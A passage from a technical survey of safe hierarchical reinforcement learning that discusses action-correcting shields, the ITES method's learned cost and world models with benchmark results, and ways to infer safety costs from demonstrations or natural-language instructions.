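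$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)} \lVert a - \tilde a_t \rVert_0.$$

The double bars with a zero denote the number of changes. The shield is the lower level of this hierarchy, so there is no trained worker below the policy. The policy's training also accounts for safety, since the reward penalises overloads and grid collapse.

Malik trained the policy on a small grid and ran two tests relevant to the shield. In one, a line on the small grid failed. In the other, the controllers ran a much larger grid without retraining. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and a load of 1 means a line is at its thermal limit.

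| Grid | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak load | Corrections per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with a line failure | Single-level, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small, with a line failure | Single-level with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small, with a line failure | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large | Single-level, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
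| Large | Hierarchy, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Malik concludes that safety works best as a property of the running system instead of something the policy has to learn. The line-failure test strongly supports combining a hierarchical controller with a shield. The shield didn't enforce the limit by itself, since the single-level controller with a shield had an average peak load of 1.14. According to the implementation notes, the shield replaces a rejected action with no action, which probably explains this result. Doing nothing is safe on a healthy grid, but it doesn't relieve a line that a failure elsewhere has already overloaded.

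The evidence is weaker on the large grid. The single-level policy without a shield did almost as well as the full system, and the evaluation averaged over only five episodes by default. The paper is also visibly a draft, with placeholder instructions in place of figures.

### What the filter has to know

A filter's great advantage is that it can enforce a constraint the worker never learns. A penalty takes effect only after the worker has had enough accidents to learn from, while a filter can block the first one. A filter can also protect a worker that someone else trained, or one in an unfamiliar place. Malik's shield could work on the large grid because it simulated that grid, regardless of what the policy had learned on the small one.

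However, the filter has to predict danger, and designs differ in how they do this. Malik's shield needs a simulator fast enough to run at every step, which Malik acknowledges may not exist for a real grid. Barrier functions need equations for how the system moves. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that designers build in advance, using a world model to analyse the risk of each action in each state. The shield classifies states as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe.

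HiSaRL needs a map and a region of attraction. The region is specific to one worker, so designers must relearn it whenever they retrain the worker. By contrast, a barrier function for the car depends only on its brakes and stays valid for any driver. To handle outdated maps, Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan train another policy that shifts the waypoints based on the last second of sensor readings.

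The safety layer needs a cost with a usable slope, and many costs don't have one. If the environment emits 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside, the slope is zero on both sides of the boundary, so the layer can't determine which change to the action would reduce the cost. Gorbov and colleagues report that Safe HIRO can't train on such a cost at all, and that with a graded cost it earned less reward than their own method, which is discussed in the next section. A designer could use the distance to the nearest hazard instead, but that requires knowing where the hazards are, which is much of what the worker was supposed to find out.

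A learned predictor such as *Bresa*'s critic needs experience instead of equations. It can only predict kinds of accident that resemble something in its data, so it can't prevent the first accidents, which happen before it has that data.

Filters that check one step at a time also don't solve the problem of a shared limit. In the four-subtask job, where the limit allows one shortcut, a filter that allows no cost on any step blocks all four shortcuts, while a filter that allows a cost of 1 per step blocks none. To permit exactly one shortcut, the filter would have to track the running total, as the manager does in the earlier designs.

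### Learning to avoid hazards or to rely on the filter

A worker that trains behind a filter may learn to avoid hazards, or it may keep proposing dangerous actions that the filter corrects. Which happens depends on whether the correction reduces the worker's intrinsic reward.

Let $F(s,\tilde a)$ be the action the filter lets through when the worker proposes $\tilde a$. The worker's return then depends on $F(s,\tilde a)$ and not directly on $\tilde a$. Two proposals that the filter corrects to the same action earn the same return, so training has no reason to favour the safer one. For the linear safety layer, whenever it makes a correction, the gradient that trains the worker is

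$$\nabla_{\tilde a}\, Q_w\big(s,g,F(s,\tilde a)\big) = \Big(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\Big)\, \nabla_a Q_w(s,g,a)\Big|_{a=F(s,\tilde a)}.$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that points along $w$, the direction in which predicted cost rises. The worker therefore gets no signal to make its proposals more or less dangerous.

In the corridor, the worker therefore relies on the filter. Whether it proposes a speed of 0.5, 0.8 or 1, the robot walks at 0.5 and arrives at the same time. If the worker began by proposing to run, it has no reason to stop proposing it, and it will run across the wet floor as soon as the filter is removed.

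In the grid, by contrast, the filter makes the patch behave like a rigid pillar. The direct route no longer reaches the subgoal, so the ten-step detour becomes the best route available, and a worker that explores enough will learn it. If the designer then removes the filter and stops training, the worker still takes the detour. If training continues, exploration will eventually reveal that the patch is passable again, and the worker will return to the six-step route because it learned that the patch was impassable but not that it was harmful.

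Even this limited learning depends on which action the system records. If it records the worker's proposal, the worker can learn that proposing a step into the patch brings it no closer to its subgoal. If it records the corrected action instead, the worker never receives data about stepping into the patch. It must then estimate that action's value from similar states, and because stepping forward usually earns reward, the estimate may well be too high. The worker could keep proposing the step and stand at the edge indefinitely.

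Deducting from the worker's reward for each correction would break the tie in the corridor, because proposing to walk would then earn more than proposing to run. This again puts a penalty in the worker's objective, but unlike with a penalty on cost, the worker can learn from the filter's interventions without having any accidents. The number of corrections is also worth recording, since a high count in the corridor would mean that the worker still proposes to run. Malik treats frequent corrections as a sign that the policy and the constraints don't fit together. By that measure, the hierarchy does far better after a line failure than the single-level controller, with 0.25 corrections per episode compared with 23.6.

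There is little direct evidence from removing a filter. On Malik's large grid, running the hierarchy without its shield raised the average peak load from 0.87 to 0.98, just short of the limit, and every episode still lasted the full 200 steps. The shield was evidently helping to limit the load. But Malik describes it as a check at execution time, so the policy probably never trained with it and couldn't have learned to rely on it. The same applies to the comparison in HiSaRL, where the worker got its shield after learning to reach waypoints.

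To measure how much a worker relies on the filter, an experimenter would have to train one worker with the filter and another without it, then run both without it. The experiment could use two kinds of hazard, based on the corridor and the grid. The two workers should be about equally dangerous if the filter only slowed the robot down during training. If it blocked the robot's way, the worker trained with it should be safer, at least until it starts learning again.

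## Training the worker on dangers predicted by a learned model

A filter corrects dangerous actions while the robot moves, so the worker may never learn to avoid them. ITES (Imagine To Ensure Safety), a method by Gorbov and colleagues, instead trains the worker to avoid danger. During training, a learned model predicts the results of the worker's next steps, and the worker is penalized for any predicted danger. Once trained, it acts without a filter.

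### A cost model and a world model

ITES learns two models from the robot's experience. The cost model, $C_M$, rates a state from 0 (safe) to 1 (hazardous). The world model, $M$, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Together they can rate a route the robot hasn't taken. The worker picks an action, the world model predicts the state it leads to, and the worker picks another action from there. The cost model rates the predicted states.

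The cost model learns from the cost the environment returns at each step. If only 2% of states are unsafe, a model that labels every state safe is right 98% of the time, so Gorbov and colleagues balance safe and unsafe examples in its training data.

A learned cost model also provides the usable slope that Safe HIRO needs. Even when trained on labels of 0 and 1, a network's output usually changes gradually near the edge of a hazard, so the worker can use the slope there to learn which way to turn.

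The world model averages the predictions of several networks, which reduces random errors but can hide a danger. If half the networks predict that the robot will slip left into a hazard and half predict that it will slip right into another, the average prediction puts the robot on the safe strip between them. Errors also compound, so one that grows by 20% per step is about 6 times as large after 10 steps and 38 times as large after 20. In one Safety Gym task, Gorbov and colleagues couldn't extend the imagined routes beyond ten steps without the predictions diverging. A hierarchy suits such a model because the worker has to look ahead only as far as its next subgoal.

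### What each level minimises

In outline, the worker's loss is

$$L_w = \mathbb{E}\big[-Q_w(s_t,g,a_t) + \beta_w\, C_M(\hat s_{t+j})\big].$$

$Q_w$ is the intrinsic return that the worker expects from action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ with subgoal $g$. The world model predicts the state $\hat s_{t+j}$, which is $j$ steps ahead, and ITES picks $j$ at random. The weight $\beta_w$ is fixed. Without the second term, the loss would be the same as in HRAC, the method on which Gorbov and colleagues built ITES, and would ignore safety costs.

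Checking one random step gives the same result on average as checking the whole route. If each of the next $k$ steps is equally likely to be chosen,

$$\mathbb{E}_j\big[C_M(\hat s_{t+j})\big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} C_M(\hat s_{t+j}),$$

and the same holds for the gradients. With $k = 10$, the program has to imagine 5.5 steps on average instead of 10, and it runs the cost model once instead of ten times. In exchange, each update is noisier. On a route where three of the ten steps are dangerous, a single draw misses the danger 70% of the time, so the worker learns about it only over many updates.

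Because the worker's loss contains an average over $k$ steps, a weight of $\beta_w$ acts like an ordinary penalty of $\beta_w/k$ per unsafe step. In the grid example, the detour becomes worthwhile at a penalty of 4/3 per hazardous cell, so with $k = 10$, $\beta_w$ would have to exceed 13.3.

The manager's loss has more terms:

$$L_m = \mathbb{E}\big[-Q_m(s_t,g) + \beta_{adj}\,L_{adj}(s_t,g) + \beta_m\, C_M(g) + \lambda\, Q^c_m(s_t,g)\big].$$

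$Q_m$ is the expected task return. $L_{adj}$ penalises subgoals that the worker can't reach in $k$ steps. It follows the method of Zhang and colleagues, who train a network on recorded trajectories to predict which states are close enough. The third term is the predicted danger of the subgoal itself. $Q^c_m$ is a cost critic, and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the cost exceeds the limit.

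The manager needs both safety terms because, as in the grid, the route to a safe subgoal can be dangerous. In that example, $C_M(g)$ is close to 0, but an accurate cost critic would predict the direct route's cost of 3, plus costs that arise after the trip. The worker's loss covers only the next few steps, so it would usually miss those later costs.

Only the manager's loss depends on the cost limit. The weight on the worker's safety term is fixed, and designers have to tune it for each kind of task. Gorbov and colleagues set it to 6 in their maze and pushing tasks but to 0.001 in Safety Gym. Since the predicted danger is at most 1, the safety term can change the worker's loss in Safety Gym by at most 0.001, which matters only when two actions are almost equally good.

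### Results in two mazes and a pushing task

Gorbov and colleagues built three long tasks to test ITES. Two are SafeAntMaze mazes, one C-shaped and one W-shaped, where a four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to a wall. The robot observes its own position and joints but not the walls. The cost model can still learn which positions are dangerous because the walls don't move. In the third task, SafePusher, a robot arm pushes an object to a target and incurs a cost of 1 for each step the object spends in a hazardous area. The table gives averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

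| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit | ITES: success rate | ITES: cost | Most successful single-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAntMaze, C-shaped | 500 | 25 | 0.88 | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 0.38, at a cost of 83.6 |
| SafeAntMaze, W-shaped | 500 | 200 | 0.35 | 183 ± 16.5 | 0.05, at a cost of 154 |
| SafePusher | 100 | 25 | 0.42 | 12.8 ± 0.87 | 0.05, at a cost of 54.7 |

ITES was the only method in this comparison that often succeeded while keeping its average cost within the limit. However, the W-shaped maze is a weak test of safety because its limit allows the robot to spend two-fifths of a full episode too close to a wall. ITES used most of that allowance and failed about two times in three.

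In the C-shaped maze, the spread of 17.3 is larger than the average cost of 15.2. Costs can't be negative, and five non-negative numbers with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 13 if they all stay within the limit of 25. So if 17.3 is the standard deviation across seeds, at least one of the five runs must have exceeded the limit. Average costs of 5, 5, 8, 12 and 46, for example, would give figures close to those reported. In the W-shaped maze, the limit is only about one standard deviation above the average, so a run over the limit wouldn't be surprising there either.

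Gorbov and colleagues claim in their abstract that ITES keeps mean costs below the limits, and the results support that. But those means are over five runs, so a designer who trains one robot could still get a run that exceeds a limit.

ITES had a smaller advantage on the shorter Safety Gym tasks, where a single-level policy can find the goal. On a task with a simulated car and a cost limit of 40, ITES scored 18.3 at a cost of 21.7, while the best single-level method scored 15.2 at a cost of 31.7. When the robot earned reward only for reaching the goal, ITES scored 8.6 and the single-level method scored 7.6.

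### Comparisons with other hierarchies

Single-level methods mostly failed the long tasks because they never reached the goal, so the comparison with other hierarchical methods is more informative about safety. Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with HRAC, which ignores cost at both levels, and with HRAC-LAG, a baseline they made by adding a Lagrange multiplier to HRAC's manager while leaving the worker to ignore cost.

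In the C-shaped maze, all three hierarchies succeeded about equally often, and Gorbov and colleagues report that ITES reduced cost violations by 42%. They attribute the reduction to ITES's learned models and describe HRAC-LAG's cost estimates as noisy. A cost critic learns from the costs of past trips, which become outdated as the worker changes. The world model can instead predict what the current worker would do. In SafePusher, ITES also succeeded 18% more often than HRAC, which suggests that avoiding the hazardous area helped with the task.

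ITES also differs from HRAC-LAG in its manager, because ITES rates the safety of each subgoal. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training the worker on danger.

The comparison with Safe HIRO is less even, because the two methods received different information about cost. The task, CarRun, rewards a simulated car for driving fast between two boundaries. The original cost only indicates whether the car has crossed a boundary, so Gorbov and colleagues gave Safe HIRO a graded cost that included the distance to the walls. Safety scores on this benchmark can be negative, and lower scores are safer. Safe HIRO earned a reward of 216 with a safety score of −480, while ITES earned 750.1 with a score of −228.7.

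Safe HIRO was safer than ITES by this measure, but it used the distance to the walls. ITES stayed out of the dangerous zone without using that information, and its results are identical for both versions of the cost. The experiment shows that ITES can work with a simpler cost signal, but it doesn't show which method would be better if both had the same information.

### Removing safety from one level at a time

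Gorbov and colleagues trained two reduced versions of ITES in the C-shaped maze to measure what each level contributes. One kept the safety terms in the manager's loss but removed them from the worker's, and the other did the reverse. This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether a manager trained with safety terms can make up for a worker that ignores safety costs.

Adding safety at the manager's level substantially reduced the cost per episode and over all of training. Adding it at the worker's level too reduced costs further and made them less variable, because it also covered the worker's path to a safe subgoal.

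Suppose the manager in the maze places a subgoal in the middle of the corridor, just around a corner. The subgoal is safe, but the shortest path to it hugs the corner, where every step has a cost. A worker that starts on the outer side of the corridor may turn wide enough to avoid that cost, while one that starts on the inner side cuts the corner. The same subgoal can therefore lead to different costs depending on where the worker starts. A worker that practices the turn in the learned model is penalized for cutting the corner, so it has a reason to turn wide from either side.

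Training the worker to avoid danger also can't make up for a manager that sets unsafe subgoals. If the manager places a subgoal right next to a wall, the worker has to enter the danger zone to reach it. With the weight of 6 that Gorbov and colleagues used in the mazes, and an imagined route of 20 steps, the safety term penalizes the worker by 0.3 per unsafe step. The worker will still enter if the intrinsic reward for reaching the subgoal outweighs the total penalty.

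How much each level contributes depends on the hazard. The danger in this maze depends only on position, and the robot can avoid most of it by staying in the middle of the corridor, so a manager that picks positions can greatly reduce the safety cost. On the wet floor that fills the corridor, only the worker could reduce it. Gorbov and colleagues tested one maze with five seeds and present the results as learning curves, so their experiment shows that both levels helped there, but not how much each contributes in general.

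Gorbov and colleagues also ran the opposite test in Safety Gym, keeping the imagined danger but removing the manager. The single-level agent was much less safe than ITES. They explain that it could imagine only ten steps ahead, not to the end of the episode, whereas the ITES manager sets safe subgoals ten steps apart. But removing the manager also removed its cost critic and its check on subgoals, so the test can't separate the effect of a longer view from the effect of those safety terms.

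### Where the danger labels come from

ITES passes a known cost on to the worker. If the environment's cost doesn't include harm to the dog, the cost model will rate a route that scalds the dog as safe, and both levels will learn to use it.

Even when the cost exists, the cost model needs examples of danger before it can predict danger for the worker. Gorbov and colleagues start with 30,000 steps of random movement. After these steps, the model recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent. Until then, the worker can be penalised for some dangers only after the robot has run into them.

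The two losses do not require labels from the environment, however. A program could instead supply them by inferring from human behavior or a written instruction that a state is dangerous. Researchers have built parts of such a system. There appears to be no published method that infers a separate safety cost from demonstrations and trains a subgoal-reaching worker on it, though work using language instead of demonstrations has come closer.

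### Inferring a cost from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning tries to recover an unwritten constraint from the behavior of an expert who respects it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a loop with two parts, which we can write as

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \ \text{ subject to } \ J(\pi,\hat c) \le d, \qquad \hat c = \arg\max_{c}\,\big[J(\hat\pi,c) - J(\pi_E,c)\big].$$

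$J(\pi,f)$ is the total of $f$ that policy $\pi$ collects, $r$ is the known reward, $\pi_E$ is the expert, and $\hat c$ is the current estimate of the cost. The left part trains a policy to earn as much as it can under that estimate. The right part then revises the estimate to assign high costs to states that the policy visits and the expert avoids.

Suppose an expert in the grid takes the ten-step detour. A policy that loses a point per step goes straight ahead, through three cells that the expert avoided, so the program marks those cells as costly. The next policy tries an eight-step route one row over, which also crosses the patch, and the program marks those cells too. This continues until no unmarked route is shorter than the expert's. The program learns nothing about hazards in the rest of the room, because neither the expert nor the policy went there.

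*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) explains why such methods need to know the reward. Many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behavior, so a program that has to infer both can't identify the right combination. The paper also warns about imperfect experts. If a person takes a detour to look out of the window, the program may infer that the direct route is dangerous.

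Hierarchies make the ambiguity worse because a worker's reward depends on its subgoal, and human demonstrators don't state their subgoals. The ten-step detour could come from a careful worker whose only subgoal was the final cell, or equally from a worker that ignores costs but whose manager gave it two waypoints at the corners of the patch. Only the careful worker would still avoid the patch if a new manager left out the waypoints.

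Park, Noseworthy and colleagues come closest to solving this in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They infer goals and constraints together, and they allow a constraint to apply to only one section of a demonstration. A person carrying a full cup keeps it upright, then tips it over the sink. A program that looked for one constraint on the whole demonstration might drop the rule about keeping the cup upright because the person sometimes tips it. Park and colleagues tested their model on two tasks in which a robot arm used tools, and it generalised to new situations. A worker pursuing a particular subgoal would need this kind of constraint, tied to one section of the task.

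*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) infers a separate reward function for each option from demonstrations. These rewards could include some of the expert's caution, but they wouldn't separate it from the task, so a designer couldn't set a limit on it or reuse it for another option.

Other methods learn which skills are risky from demonstrations that include known accidents. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, compress short sequences of actions into skills and train a network to predict whether a skill will lead to a violation. Because accidents are rare in their data and a skill that narrowly avoided one isn't necessarily safe, they treat the accident-free examples as unlabelled and correct for the share that is probably dangerous. Before acting, the agent samples many skills, keeps those with the lowest predicted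 risk, samples more skills similar to them, and repeats. *SAFER* (2022) also learns from both safe and unsafe examples, because training only on successes leaves out information about what went wrong. Both methods need someone to label the accidents.

Constraint inference may also need many demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number by choosing the start and goal of each new demonstration to resolve the remaining uncertainty about the constraints. In the grid, asking a person to walk between two points on either side of the patch reveals much more than asking for a walk along the far wall. A manager already chooses goals for its worker, so in principle it could also choose them for a human demonstrator.

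### Writing a cost from a sentence

Telling the robot about a danger may be easier than demonstrating how to avoid it. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes separate reward functions for the manager and the worker as short programs. The worker earns the usual reward for completing its current subtask, plus an extra reward that the language model writes from an instruction and that can depend on the state, the subtask and the action.

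In one test, a simulated agent delivered supplies in a disaster area and was told to avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In another, it moved apples and eggs from a table to a sink and had to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. Qian and colleagues scored how well the workers followed these instructions, with 0 as the best score.

| Worker's reward | Disaster area: average score | Disaster area: perfect scores | Kitchen: average score | Kitchen: perfect scores |
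|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask completion only | −16.46 | 0% | −23.38 | 0% |
| Plus a written reward that ignores the subtask | −2.62 | 62.5% | −35.20 | 0% |
| Plus a written reward that depends on the subtask | −0.69 | 76.9% | −3.75 | 75% |

The cost-blind worker (top row) completed its subtasks but never fully followed the instruction in any of its five training runs per environment.

The kitchen results also show a limit of the ordinary cost $c(s,a)$, which depends only on the state and the action. An agent walking past the stool may be on its way to an egg or to an apple, and the state doesn't show which. The written reward that ignored the subtask penalised the agent only when it picked up or put down an egg, so the agent didn't learn to avoid the stool on the way. If a cost depends on the purpose of a trip and the state doesn't show that purpose, the cost has to take the subgoal as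 an input. In the disaster area, the state shows whether the agent is carrying supplies, and both written rewards worked fairly well.

These scores cover only the written rewards under which the agent still completed its task. For the disaster area, the percentages imply that 13 of the 24 drafts of the subtask-dependent reward met this condition and 10 of those 13 led to perfect safety scores. The written rewards also act as fixed penalties, so they don't enforce a cost limit.

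Other methods use language models to specify a cost instead of a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses them to predict whether an agent is violating a written constraint, without a ground-truth cost function. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model uses a description of the cost to write a function that returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones. Its prompt includes instructions to be "a little more conservative" and to count near misses as unsafe. ITES trains its cost model on the same kind of label, so a designer could try combining it with this method. *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a filter to enforce instructions for robot navigation, and notes that only a handful of earlier works derived explicit safety constraints from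 language.

Labels from general-purpose models can be unreliable. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used the CLIP model to score how closely images from a driving simulator matched descriptions of safe and dangerous situations, and added these scores to the training of single-level agents. The share of episodes with very high costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. In a separate racing task, none of the scores rose during the 40 steps before a collision. ITES's labels wouldn't need to predict a crash, because its world model predicts future states, but they would still have to identify the crash when it happened.

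All these methods need somebody to describe the danger in words. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would notice household hazards, such as a tap left running, without being told. The models planned a simulated robot's actions one step at a time. The best setup completed 29% of the tasks safely when the instructions stated the safety constraints, but no setup exceeded 3% when the instructions left them out. The tested models were from 2025 and included GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, so the strongest current models may do much better.

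*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (November 2026) describes a system that keeps a growing collection of safety constraints. One model selects the constraints that apply to the task and scene, and a planner uses them to make a plan. An inspector then checks the plan, sends back any constraints the planner needs to reconsider, and adds any new ones it identifies to the collection. A rule about hot drinks and dogs could be added this way and then applied to other tasks. However, the constraints go to the planner, so a designer would still have to turn them into costs for the worker that carries out the plan.
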